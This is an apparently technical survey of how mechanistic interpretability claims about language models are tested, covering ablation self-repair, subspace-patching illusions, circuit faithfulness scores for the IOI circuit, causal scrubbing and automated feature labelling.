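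More recent work complicates this. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers counteract one another even in ordinary runs. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tends to partly reverse what the layer just before it wrote. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. That may sound small, but for random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B's, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from the mean. (Against a stricter baseline that uses each layer's real outputs, a typical case is about three.)

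Patrawala and colleagues also report evidence from interventions that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. If so, ablating a layer removes its output but also some of the next layer's correction, so the measured effect understates how much the layer wrote. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so experience with the IOI circuit may be a poor guide to ablations in newer models.

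### Swapping a direction can activate a dormant pathway

A different problem arises when the experimenter swaps a single direction, as DAS does, instead of a component's whole output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a tiny network that copies its input x:

hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

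Here h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ also holds x but does not affect the output. h₂ can affect the output, but in a normal run it is always 0. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the direction held x, but the swap produced it by using the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to make h₂ nonzero.

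Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for name order in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to IOI. This layer computes 3,072 values and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later computation. For comparison, they also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, which the name movers read. The percentages below show how much each swap reduced the logit difference. A value above 100% means that the model on average preferred the other name.

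| What they swapped | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

(For the residual stream, "ignored" means having no effect on where the three main name movers attend.) The MLP direction worked mainly because of a part that later layers can't read, whereas the residual stream direction hardly depended on such a part. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, but even this demanding test on unseen inputs didn't expose the problem.

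### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu and colleagues obtained similar results for both locations, but they reject the word "illusion" and argue that a faithful direction can fail the same test. In the tiny network, swapping along h₃ gives the correct output of 5. Removing the part of h₃ that the output ignores leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction gives only 1.8.

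This counterexample depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length, which is less than one. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for a direction of length one. With the direction rescaled to that length, the swap gives 5 again, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the output depends on only one direction, and the remainders of both h₃ and the misleading direction point along it. We therefore can't use the tiny network to determine whether the test works.

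Wu and colleagues' more general point is better supported. A part that has no effect on later layers does not prove an illusion, because real inputs also make activations vary along directions that have no effect on those layers.

They also doubt that the MLP direction has much effect. Swapping it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and note that a probability falling from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. That example is far from the IOI case, though. There, the average logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% reduction would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a significant effect for one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer and three shifts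 of this size would change it.

A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is more open to criticism. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on one pair supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

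The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the mechanism. The MLP might contain two real representations of name order that normally cancel out, and a swap might separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. But they concede that they have no definition of a "true" mechanistic explanation, and that their conclusion assumes that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of such cancellation as a discovery about the network's causal structure. On either view, a successful swap alone doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction to produce its answer.

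### Checks that reveal each failure

Researchers can detect abnormal activations by comparing the patched values with those from ordinary runs. When Makelov and colleagues did this, the MLP's output distinguished the two name orders only weakly before the swap, but strongly in the opposite direction afterward. Repeating the experiment with other replacement values also helps. McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation because the effect of using a single prompt varied so much.

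A direct effect much larger than the ablation effect suggests self-repair. The experimenter can recalculate the direct effect of every later layer after the ablation to see which ones changed, then ablate the component together with its suspected backups. Denoising also helps because, in the OR case, where any one of several components is enough to produce the behavior, it finds components that noising misses.

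The basic checks for a learned direction are to swap the whole component, and to remove the direction's ignored part, rescale the rest to length one and swap along that. The experimenter should also measure whether the remaining part varies between prompts in ordinary runs, since a dormant direction barely varies. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because everything written earlier at that position has to pass through it. None of these checks is conclusive alone. For example, swapping a whole component will also have no effect if it contains two real representations that cancel out.

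## Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues write F(C) for the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C run normally. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats. They did not ablate the MLP layers, so the circuit's score also includes what those layers contribute.

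### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and K a set of heads that the experimenter removes, so that C \ K is the circuit without them. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every K drawn from the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, some K drawn from the circuit's other heads makes |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| large.

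The IOI circuit scored 3.10 and the model scored 3.56. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of the model's score, so the circuit achieved 87% of that score.

Completeness compares how the circuit and the full model respond when the same set of heads, K, is removed from both. If the model has backup heads that the circuit omits, removing K will hurt the circuit more than the model. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the researchers tried random sets, whole groups such as the name movers, and sets built one head at a time by a greedy search to maximize the gap. The random sets and whole groups gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the test, and it is unclear why, because most of the sets responsible mixed heads from several groups.

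Every head passed the minimality test, but the bar was low, since an effect of 1% of the model's logit difference was enough.

Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit, which omits the backup and negative name movers, would look better than their full circuit on faithfulness alone, because its gap from the model was only 0.1. Removing random sets or whole groups of components showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both.

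### The normalised score

Most later work reports faithfulness as a fraction:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

F(∅) is the result of ablating every component that could have been in the circuit. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit has 3.0. If the fully ablated model has 0.5, faithfulness is 2.5/3.0 = 0.83. If the ablated model has −1.0 instead, faithfulness is 4.0/4.5 = 0.89. The circuit's logit difference is the same in both cases, so the higher score comes entirely from the lower baseline. We expect a negative baseline if the replacement values come from a prompt whose answer is the wrong name, because they push the model towards that name.

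The same formula can score the model without the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call this completeness, and a good circuit scores close to 0. They found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures when Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. This version of completeness tests only one K, the whole circuit, so it is much easier to compute than the original, but it can miss gaps like those found by the greedy search, which may appear only when part of the circuit is removed.

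Ablating the circuit tests whether the intact model depends on it, which faithfulness doesn't test. But a large effect could also mean that the circuit contains general-purpose components that many tasks need. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract the average damage the same ablation does to other tasks.

Adding up the effects of single components is a poor way to build a circuit, because later components can compensate for an ablated one. Ablating the name movers of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, so the backups looked more important. Holding samples of later components at their normal values, so that they could not compensate, reversed the order, with an effect of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

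### What moves the score

Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit with several variations on the original method, which had given 87%.

| Variation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
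| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where the other name comes first |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

None of these variations is obviously wrong. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit in terms of connections and token positions, so Miller and colleagues think ablating connections at those positions best represents the hypothesis. Ablating connections this way gave a median score well over 100%.

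Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one of these choices in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Using the normalised formula, they scored the same 26 heads at 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with resampled values. A circuit of 402 connections found by an automated search scored 1.167 with averages and 0.887 with resampled values.

A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, so something outside the circuit normally reduces that lead. Miller and colleagues' version of the score divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, and a negative score in that version means that the circuit favours the wrong name.

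Very large percentages can also come from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The totals are 4.01 and 4, so the circuit appears to recover 99.8% of the behaviour. But the percentages for the individual sentences are 75% and 10,000%, which average about 5,000%. Miller and colleagues found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average because sentences where its logit difference is too high offset sentences where it is too low.

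Whether overshooting counts as a success depends on how researchers summarise the scores. One common summary is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, which rewards scores above 1. Another is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises deviations in either direction. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, a set of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model. This is good evidence that the heads can do the task, but it also means they don't reproduce the model's behaviour exactly.

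The ablation method can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

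Conmy and colleagues (2023) had tested three automated search methods on this model. The methods used resampling, but the answer key was for zero ablation, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the answer key for resampling, and adapted two of them to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same applies to IOI. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit is supposed to include whatever makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation if the claim assumes the model will predict a name and concerns only which one.

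### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and for this it only needs to put them in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model, and gave each circuit two scores:

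- Validation faithfulness, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on 100 prompts. They computed it with resampled, average and zero replacement values.
- Held-out agreement, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, always with resampled values.

A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher F. Four of the 14 tasks came from earlier studies of trained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. For this task, Q measures whether the circuit's answer is a valid year instead of whether it matches the model's answer. The other ten tasks came from InterpBench, a set of semi-synthetic transformers with specified circuits.

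In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the circuits by swapping components of a known circuit for components outside it. With resampling, they found misranked pairs in all 14 tasks, at rates between 0.7% and 16.3%. With zero replacement, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F had a Q about 25 points lower on average.

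The second experiment used circuits that four automated search methods found for the tasks from trained language models. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and ACDC removes connections one at a time.

| Method | Pairs misranked with resampling | Average difference in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
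| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

The differences in Q are small. Geng and colleagues ran each held-out prompt with three different sets of replacement values, so for most of these tasks one point of Q is 3 answers out of 300. F and Q come from different prompts, so chance alone would misrank some pairs this close. Serious failures were rarer. In 144 of the 15,948 comparisons between circuits from these methods, across all three kinds of replacement, the KL divergence, the logit difference and a similar measure based on probabilities all favoured a circuit whose Q was at least 5 points lower.

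A more basic limitation is that Q is an intervention score. Running a circuit requires replacing the rest of the model with something, and Q always uses resampling. The 53.4% therefore shows that scores from zero replacement and resampling disagree about which circuit is better, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to the real mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

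The InterpBench results are less open to this objection because the right circuit is known. On one of these tasks, the specified circuit gave the model's answer 99.89% of the time. Yet when Geng and colleagues compared it with their edited versions using zero replacement, the wrong circuit scored better in 71.7% of pairs, with an average difference in Q of 61 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive inputs from the rest of the model, and replacing those inputs changes what the components compute. A circuit may score well because it still works with the replacement values. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which Q differed by at least 0.5 points and F ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside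 the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they could choose from was enough.

This supports their explanation, since the circuits themselves did not change. But the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed, and 50 attempts gave the search many chances to succeed. The more often the same search would overturn a correct ranking, the weaker this evidence is.

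### What averages hide

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for inputs on which three published circuits fail badly. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between model and circuit for all million pairs.

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
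| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring (naming the next argument of a Python function) | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit did worst on the IOI sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". The replacement values came from a sentence in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and then Daniel gives a drink. "Them" would be a sensible ending for that sentence, so components outside the circuit seem to have had a large influence on the answer.

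The absolute values in the table are hard to interpret. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer was still the right name, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13 for a single word. For Greater-Than, the circuit and the model had the same top answer in all ten worst pairs. The divergence was high mainly because few later years fit the ordinary prompt, while almost any year fits the corrupted one.

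uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI sentences often involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that some components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten worst pairs also fit another explanation. In all of them, a man gives something to a woman, while the corrupted sentence names only men, so gender might matter more than romance.

The original IOI experiments kept the place and object the same in both sentences. With that restriction, the circuits did better on average, but the worst IOI pair was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

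The number of prompts limits what such a search can establish. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, about 1,050 independent samples are enough for their 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. But sampling can't bound the worst case, because the samples may not include the worst input.

Average scores also don't show how a circuit behaves when the model makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues reason that an explanation of a model's behaviour should reproduce its wrong answers as well as its right ones. They had GPT-2 small choose between the two names in 100,000 IOI sentences, and it chose the wrong one in 884. They then measured agreement between the model and the circuit separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

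With averages as replacement values, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of its right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong ones. Errors are so rare that overall agreement would still be nearly 99%. Three circuits found by automated methods also matched the model much less often on its errors, with the best reproducing 41.7% of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error outputs the right name. By these figures, Wang and colleagues' circuit corrects about 750 of the model's errors and adds about 500 of its own, so it is slightly more accurate at IOI than the model.

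This might be partly because models tend to make errors when the two names have similar scores, when a small change can reverse the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. The gap persisted for every IOI circuit they tested, though it shrank in several other tasks.

Resampling raised the IOI circuit's agreement with the model on errors to 40.6% but lowered its agreement on right answers to 91.2%. But one automatically discovered Docstring circuit matched the model's errors more often than its right answers (69.4% versus 65.6%).

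Zhang and colleagues also looked for what the IOI circuit was missing. They restored 63 combinations of a head and a token position, chosen to recover errors, and tested the larger circuit on new sentences. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. When they added similar heads at random instead, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

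The restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, among other things. For 137 sentences, only the larger circuit reproduced the error. Replacing what the restored heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack" restored the right answer in 107 of them. Much of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. The three-step account of IOI gives the object no role, so these errors reveal a real omission. They also make it more plausible that the object contributed to the failures uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, though neither study shows which property of the object matters.

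### What a good score supports

The IOI circuit's score of 87% shows that its 26 heads are largely sufficient for the behaviour, but only under the conditions of the test. The test used sentences from 15 templates, left the MLP layers running, and replaced the outputs of the other heads with their averages over three-name sentences.

A reader needs the raw values of F(M), F(C) and F(∅) to interpret a faithfulness score, because the fraction alone doesn't show whether the baseline is low. The reader also needs the replacement values, the token positions, the method of averaging, and the size of the circuit in heads or connections. A score from a second kind of replacement shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement.

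Faithfulness leaves some things out, so researchers should also report what happens when they ablate the circuit itself, how scores vary between prompts, and how often the circuit agrees with the model, counted separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size is also useful, but this test is easy to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits ranked above their random counterparts.

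A slightly higher score is weak grounds for choosing one circuit over another. The choice is safer if the difference is larger than the variation between samples of prompts and remains when researchers change the replacement values.

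## Testing a whole hypothesis by causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score depends on which heads are in a circuit, not on what researchers claim those heads compute. The IOI circuit would still keep 87% of the model's logit difference if every label on its heads were wrong. Causal scrubbing tests the labels as well. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how to derive the test mechanically from the hypothesis, so that researchers don't have to invent a new ablation for each claim. The method randomly selects from the swaps that the hypothesis permits, applies them throughout the network in a single run, and gives one score for the whole explanation.

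### The algorithm

The researcher writes the hypothesis as two graphs and a map between them. One graph is the network's computation, divided into parts such as attention heads. The other is the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether the first number is above 3. The map matches each node of the interpretation to a part of the network, and any arrow between two nodes must also exist between the matching parts. According to the hypothesis, parts of the network not matched to any node are irrelevant to the behaviour.

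The hypothesis doesn't have to specify how a part encodes its value. It implies only that two inputs are interchangeable at that part if its partner has the same value on both. The algorithm uses this recursively:

1. Choose a random reference input from the dataset and start at the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the current one and has a partner, choose a random input on which the partner has the same value as on the reference input. This becomes the reference input for that part.
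3. For the parts that feed into the current one and have no partner, choose one random input and use their activations from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from each part with a partner until every path reaches the network's input, then compute the activations back up to the output.
5. Compare the output with the right answer for the original reference input.

Causal scrubbing takes every replacement value from a real input, as resample ablation does. If the hypothesis is correct, no swap should change the behaviour, whereas an interchange intervention may be expected to change the answer.

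The researchers measure behaviour by the loss, a penalty that is higher the less probability the model gives to the right answer. They average it over many reference inputs and, in the simplest case, report:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss) × 100%

The shuffled loss is the loss the model would get if the correct answers were shuffled at random among the inputs. The causal scrubbing score, like a faithfulness score, can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

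### A small case

In an example from Redwood Research, a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results, while part C is irrelevant.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "true". The algorithm can give D any other input with the answer "true", such as (8, 0, 4). On that input, the hypothesis assigns true to A and false to B. A can therefore read its first number from (5, 6, 7), B can read its second number from (1, 2, 9), and C can run on anything. If the hypothesis is right, D will still output "true", even though its signals come from unrelated inputs.

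To see how the score works, suppose that the first two numbers are each above 3 half the time, independently of each other, and that the network is always right. The loss is the share of wrong answers. Someone claims that only the first number matters. Scrubbing preserves whether the first number is above 3 but takes the second from a random input.

| Numbers above 3 in the reference input | Right answer | Chance of a wrong answer after scrubbing |
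|---|---|---|
| Neither | False | 1/2 |
| Only the second | True | 1/2 |
| Only the first | True | 0 |
| Both | True | 0 |

The scrubbed loss is the average, 1/4. With shuffled answers, the network's output and the answer are each "true" three-quarters of the time, so they disagree in 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 of cases. The claim therefore recovers (3/8 − 1/4) / (3/8 − 0) = 33% of the loss.

The correct hypothesis recovers 100%. So does the claim that the network's output represents whether either number is above 3, even though it doesn't explain how the network works this out. That claim permits swaps only between inputs with the same answer, and these swaps can't lower the score.

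### Balanced parentheses

Redwood's first study used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that isn't open. The researchers believed from earlier work that two heads compared the counts and a third checked the nesting. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when they added to it that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis.

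They then specified where the heads get their information. Doing this for the counting heads brought the score to 88%, doing it for the nesting head brought it to 84%, and doing it for both brought it to 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. The final version combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. The model's loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30, which is very high because the model stays confident even when shuffling makes it wrong. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% would produce a loss of about 0.57, or 87% on this scale. The researchers acknowledged that their final hypothesis, with a loss of 1.22, did worse than this constant guess. They still considered the result meaningful because the scrubbed model remains very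 confident, so each error adds a lot to its loss. They expected that rescaling its confidence would make it much better than the constant guess.

Another of their checks shows that a single claim can add little to the score. The hypothesis says that the counting heads rely on an earlier head, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses. When the researchers replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%, compared with 88% when they followed the hypothesis.

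### Induction

The second study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, examined a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. For example, if "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head predicts "ley" after the second "urs". On the standard account, its query comes from the current token, its key comes from a first-layer head that records the previous token, and its value is the token to copy.

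Here a score of 0% corresponds to the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text (0.213), and 100% to the model's own loss (0.160), so the scores are not comparable with those for parentheses. The researchers scrubbed the query, key and value separately and then all together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
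| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous-token head attends differently near certain words and punctuation | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

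The standard account was seriously incomplete. Testing its parts separately would have hidden how incomplete it was, because their errors compound. In every row, the combined score is within 1.5 points of the product of the other three (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36 in the first row).

The researchers chose a more specific hypothesis over the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring hypothesis reached 91% by leaving four heads alone, which reveals little about what those heads do. Redwood Research prefers specific explanations, other things being equal, but offers no measure of specificity. Scores are therefore most informative when competing hypotheses are about equally detailed.

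### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the dataset, because both permit the same swaps. In IOI sentences, the only capitalised word that repeats is a name, so a head that detects repeated names would look the same as one that detects repeated capitalised words. The method also can't make a swap for which the dataset has no suitable input. Because it requires exact equality, if a part encodes a continuous quantity, the method won't swap two inputs on which that quantity is almost the same. The researchers experimented with a generalised version that allows such swaps, but it raised conceptual problems they had not solved.

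If a hypothesis leaves out a part that works against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, its score can improve, hiding the damage caused by other omissions.

Something similar happened in the parentheses study. An early account of the nesting head's input recovered 77% of the loss. The researchers then split the input at each position into four pieces and took each piece from a different string. This should have been a harder test, but the score rose to 84%. Some strings contained evidence of imbalance that the hypothesis didn't cover. Such evidence at a single position could push the head's output toward "unbalanced", but mixing pieces from several strings diluted the evidence.

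The researchers rejected the higher score and proposed letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way affected the score most. Here the adversary would ask for all four pieces to come from the same string, which the hypothesis also permits, and the score would return to 77%. They think this process would probably solve the problem of omissions. Until then, they regard a high score as an argument that later evidence can overturn, not as a proof.

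Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on synthetic graphs whose workings they knew. Causal scrubbing recognised true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was. But some false hypotheses recovered the full loss, because scrubbing improved the results on some inputs enough to offset worse results on others. This is mainly a risk when the original model has a high loss, since scrubbing can't improve on a model that is already perfect.

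*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also argues that the method can't distinguish hypotheses that give the same outputs. A commenter replied that this depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. If it only says "sorts the list", any sorting algorithm will pass. If it breaks quicksort into several nodes and the network actually uses mergesort, the swaps should damage the output.

A more basic problem is that causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite the network's graph in any way that preserves its outputs on the dataset. They need this freedom to test, for example, whether one direction in a head's output carries the information. But it would also let them replace the network with a lookup table, and a hypothesis about the table would not explain the network's mechanism. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems in *Rigorously Testing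 Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood post.

### Comparing outputs instead of losses

Two models can have the same loss but give different outputs. One commenter imagined a network that outputs sin(x), scored on data where the right answer is always 0. If scrubbing changed the output to cos(x), the average squared error over a full cycle would still be 1/2. The hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss even though nearly every output had changed. The commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed output with the original output for each input.

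The researchers agreed that this would produce fewer false positives, but they did not agree that it would solve the problem. Suppose two parts each add sin(x) and a third subtracts it. A hypothesis that includes only one of the first two parts still matches the output exactly, because the two parts it misses cancel out. Comparing outputs also requires the researcher to explain the model's random noise, which may not be of interest.

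These are reasons to supplement output comparison with other measures rather than omit it. The researchers warned that a hypothesis that does well on one measure and badly on all the others has probably overfitted to that measure. Zhang and colleagues later illustrated this danger on IOI, where they found that the circuit and the model mostly made different errors.

### Use since 2022

Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a causal claim about a circuit, but the full procedure seems to have been practical mainly for very small models. In the comments on the Redwood Research post, one researcher reports that it has worked fairly well on many of these, including networks trained on modular addition, where the existing explanation held up. In the larger GPT-2 small, Variengien, who helped discover the IOI circuit, scrubbed every attention head outside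 it but left the MLP layers intact. Buck Shlegeris, who co-invented causal scrubbing, called Redwood's IOI results "mediocre".

Parts of causal scrubbing are more widely used than the full method. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits.

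One obstacle is the computation required, because the algorithm follows every path through the interpretation separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of layers. An interpretation with ten layers of two nodes each, where the output and every node take input from both nodes in the layer below, has 1,024 paths.

Shlegeris suggests that the lack of follow-up is also because the method is moderately annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field isn't very focused on checking faithfulness. He thinks the explanations look bad because they are bad. He also came to doubt that he knew what a score of 20% or 50% meant. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. The negative results contributed to Redwood's decision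 to stop working on interpretability.

Causal scrubbing was still a hard standard to meet in 2025, even for models designed to be easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies transformers in which most weights are zero, and its validation draws heavily on causal scrubbing. The circuits were not fully faithful by that standard. In early trials, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so the researchers used mean ablation instead. They argue that this loses little, because unnatural activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help it.

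## Testing descriptions of features and activations

Causal scrubbing can test a component's label only after someone turns the label into a rule a computer can apply. The label on an SAE feature is usually a short English phrase, and one dictionary may need millions of them. Language models therefore write most of these labels and also score them, so a validator has to check both the labels and the scores.

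### Why the strongest examples mislead

People usually describe a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators gave conflicting descriptions of the same directions in BERT, and called this an "interpretability illusion". The ten strongest passages out of a million are an unusual sample, and they depend on what the dataset contains. Suppose a direction responds to disappointment of any kind. In a collection of sports reports, its strongest passages will all be about lost matches. "Lost matches" will look like an excellent description, but it will fail on restaurant reviews, where the direction responds to disappointing meals.

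The passages that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead within a single dataset. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the same features from different samples of passages. The model described one feature as being about buffers that separate or protect things when it was given the passages that activated the feature most strongly. When it was given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, its description also covered cushions, zones and the television character Buffy. Another model predicted which passages activated the feature with 93% accuracy using the broader description and 74% using the narrower one.

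A wider sample doesn't always produce a better description. For a second feature, the passages that activated it most strongly produced a description about food that was 89% accurate. The wider sample produced a vague description about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The automated procedure goes like this:

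1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show some of the active passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
3. Give the description and a set of test passages to a language model, the scorer, which has to predict where the feature is active without seeing the activations.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 to describe neurons in GPT-2, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. Their test is called simulation. The scorer predicts how active the neuron is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the truth:

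r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

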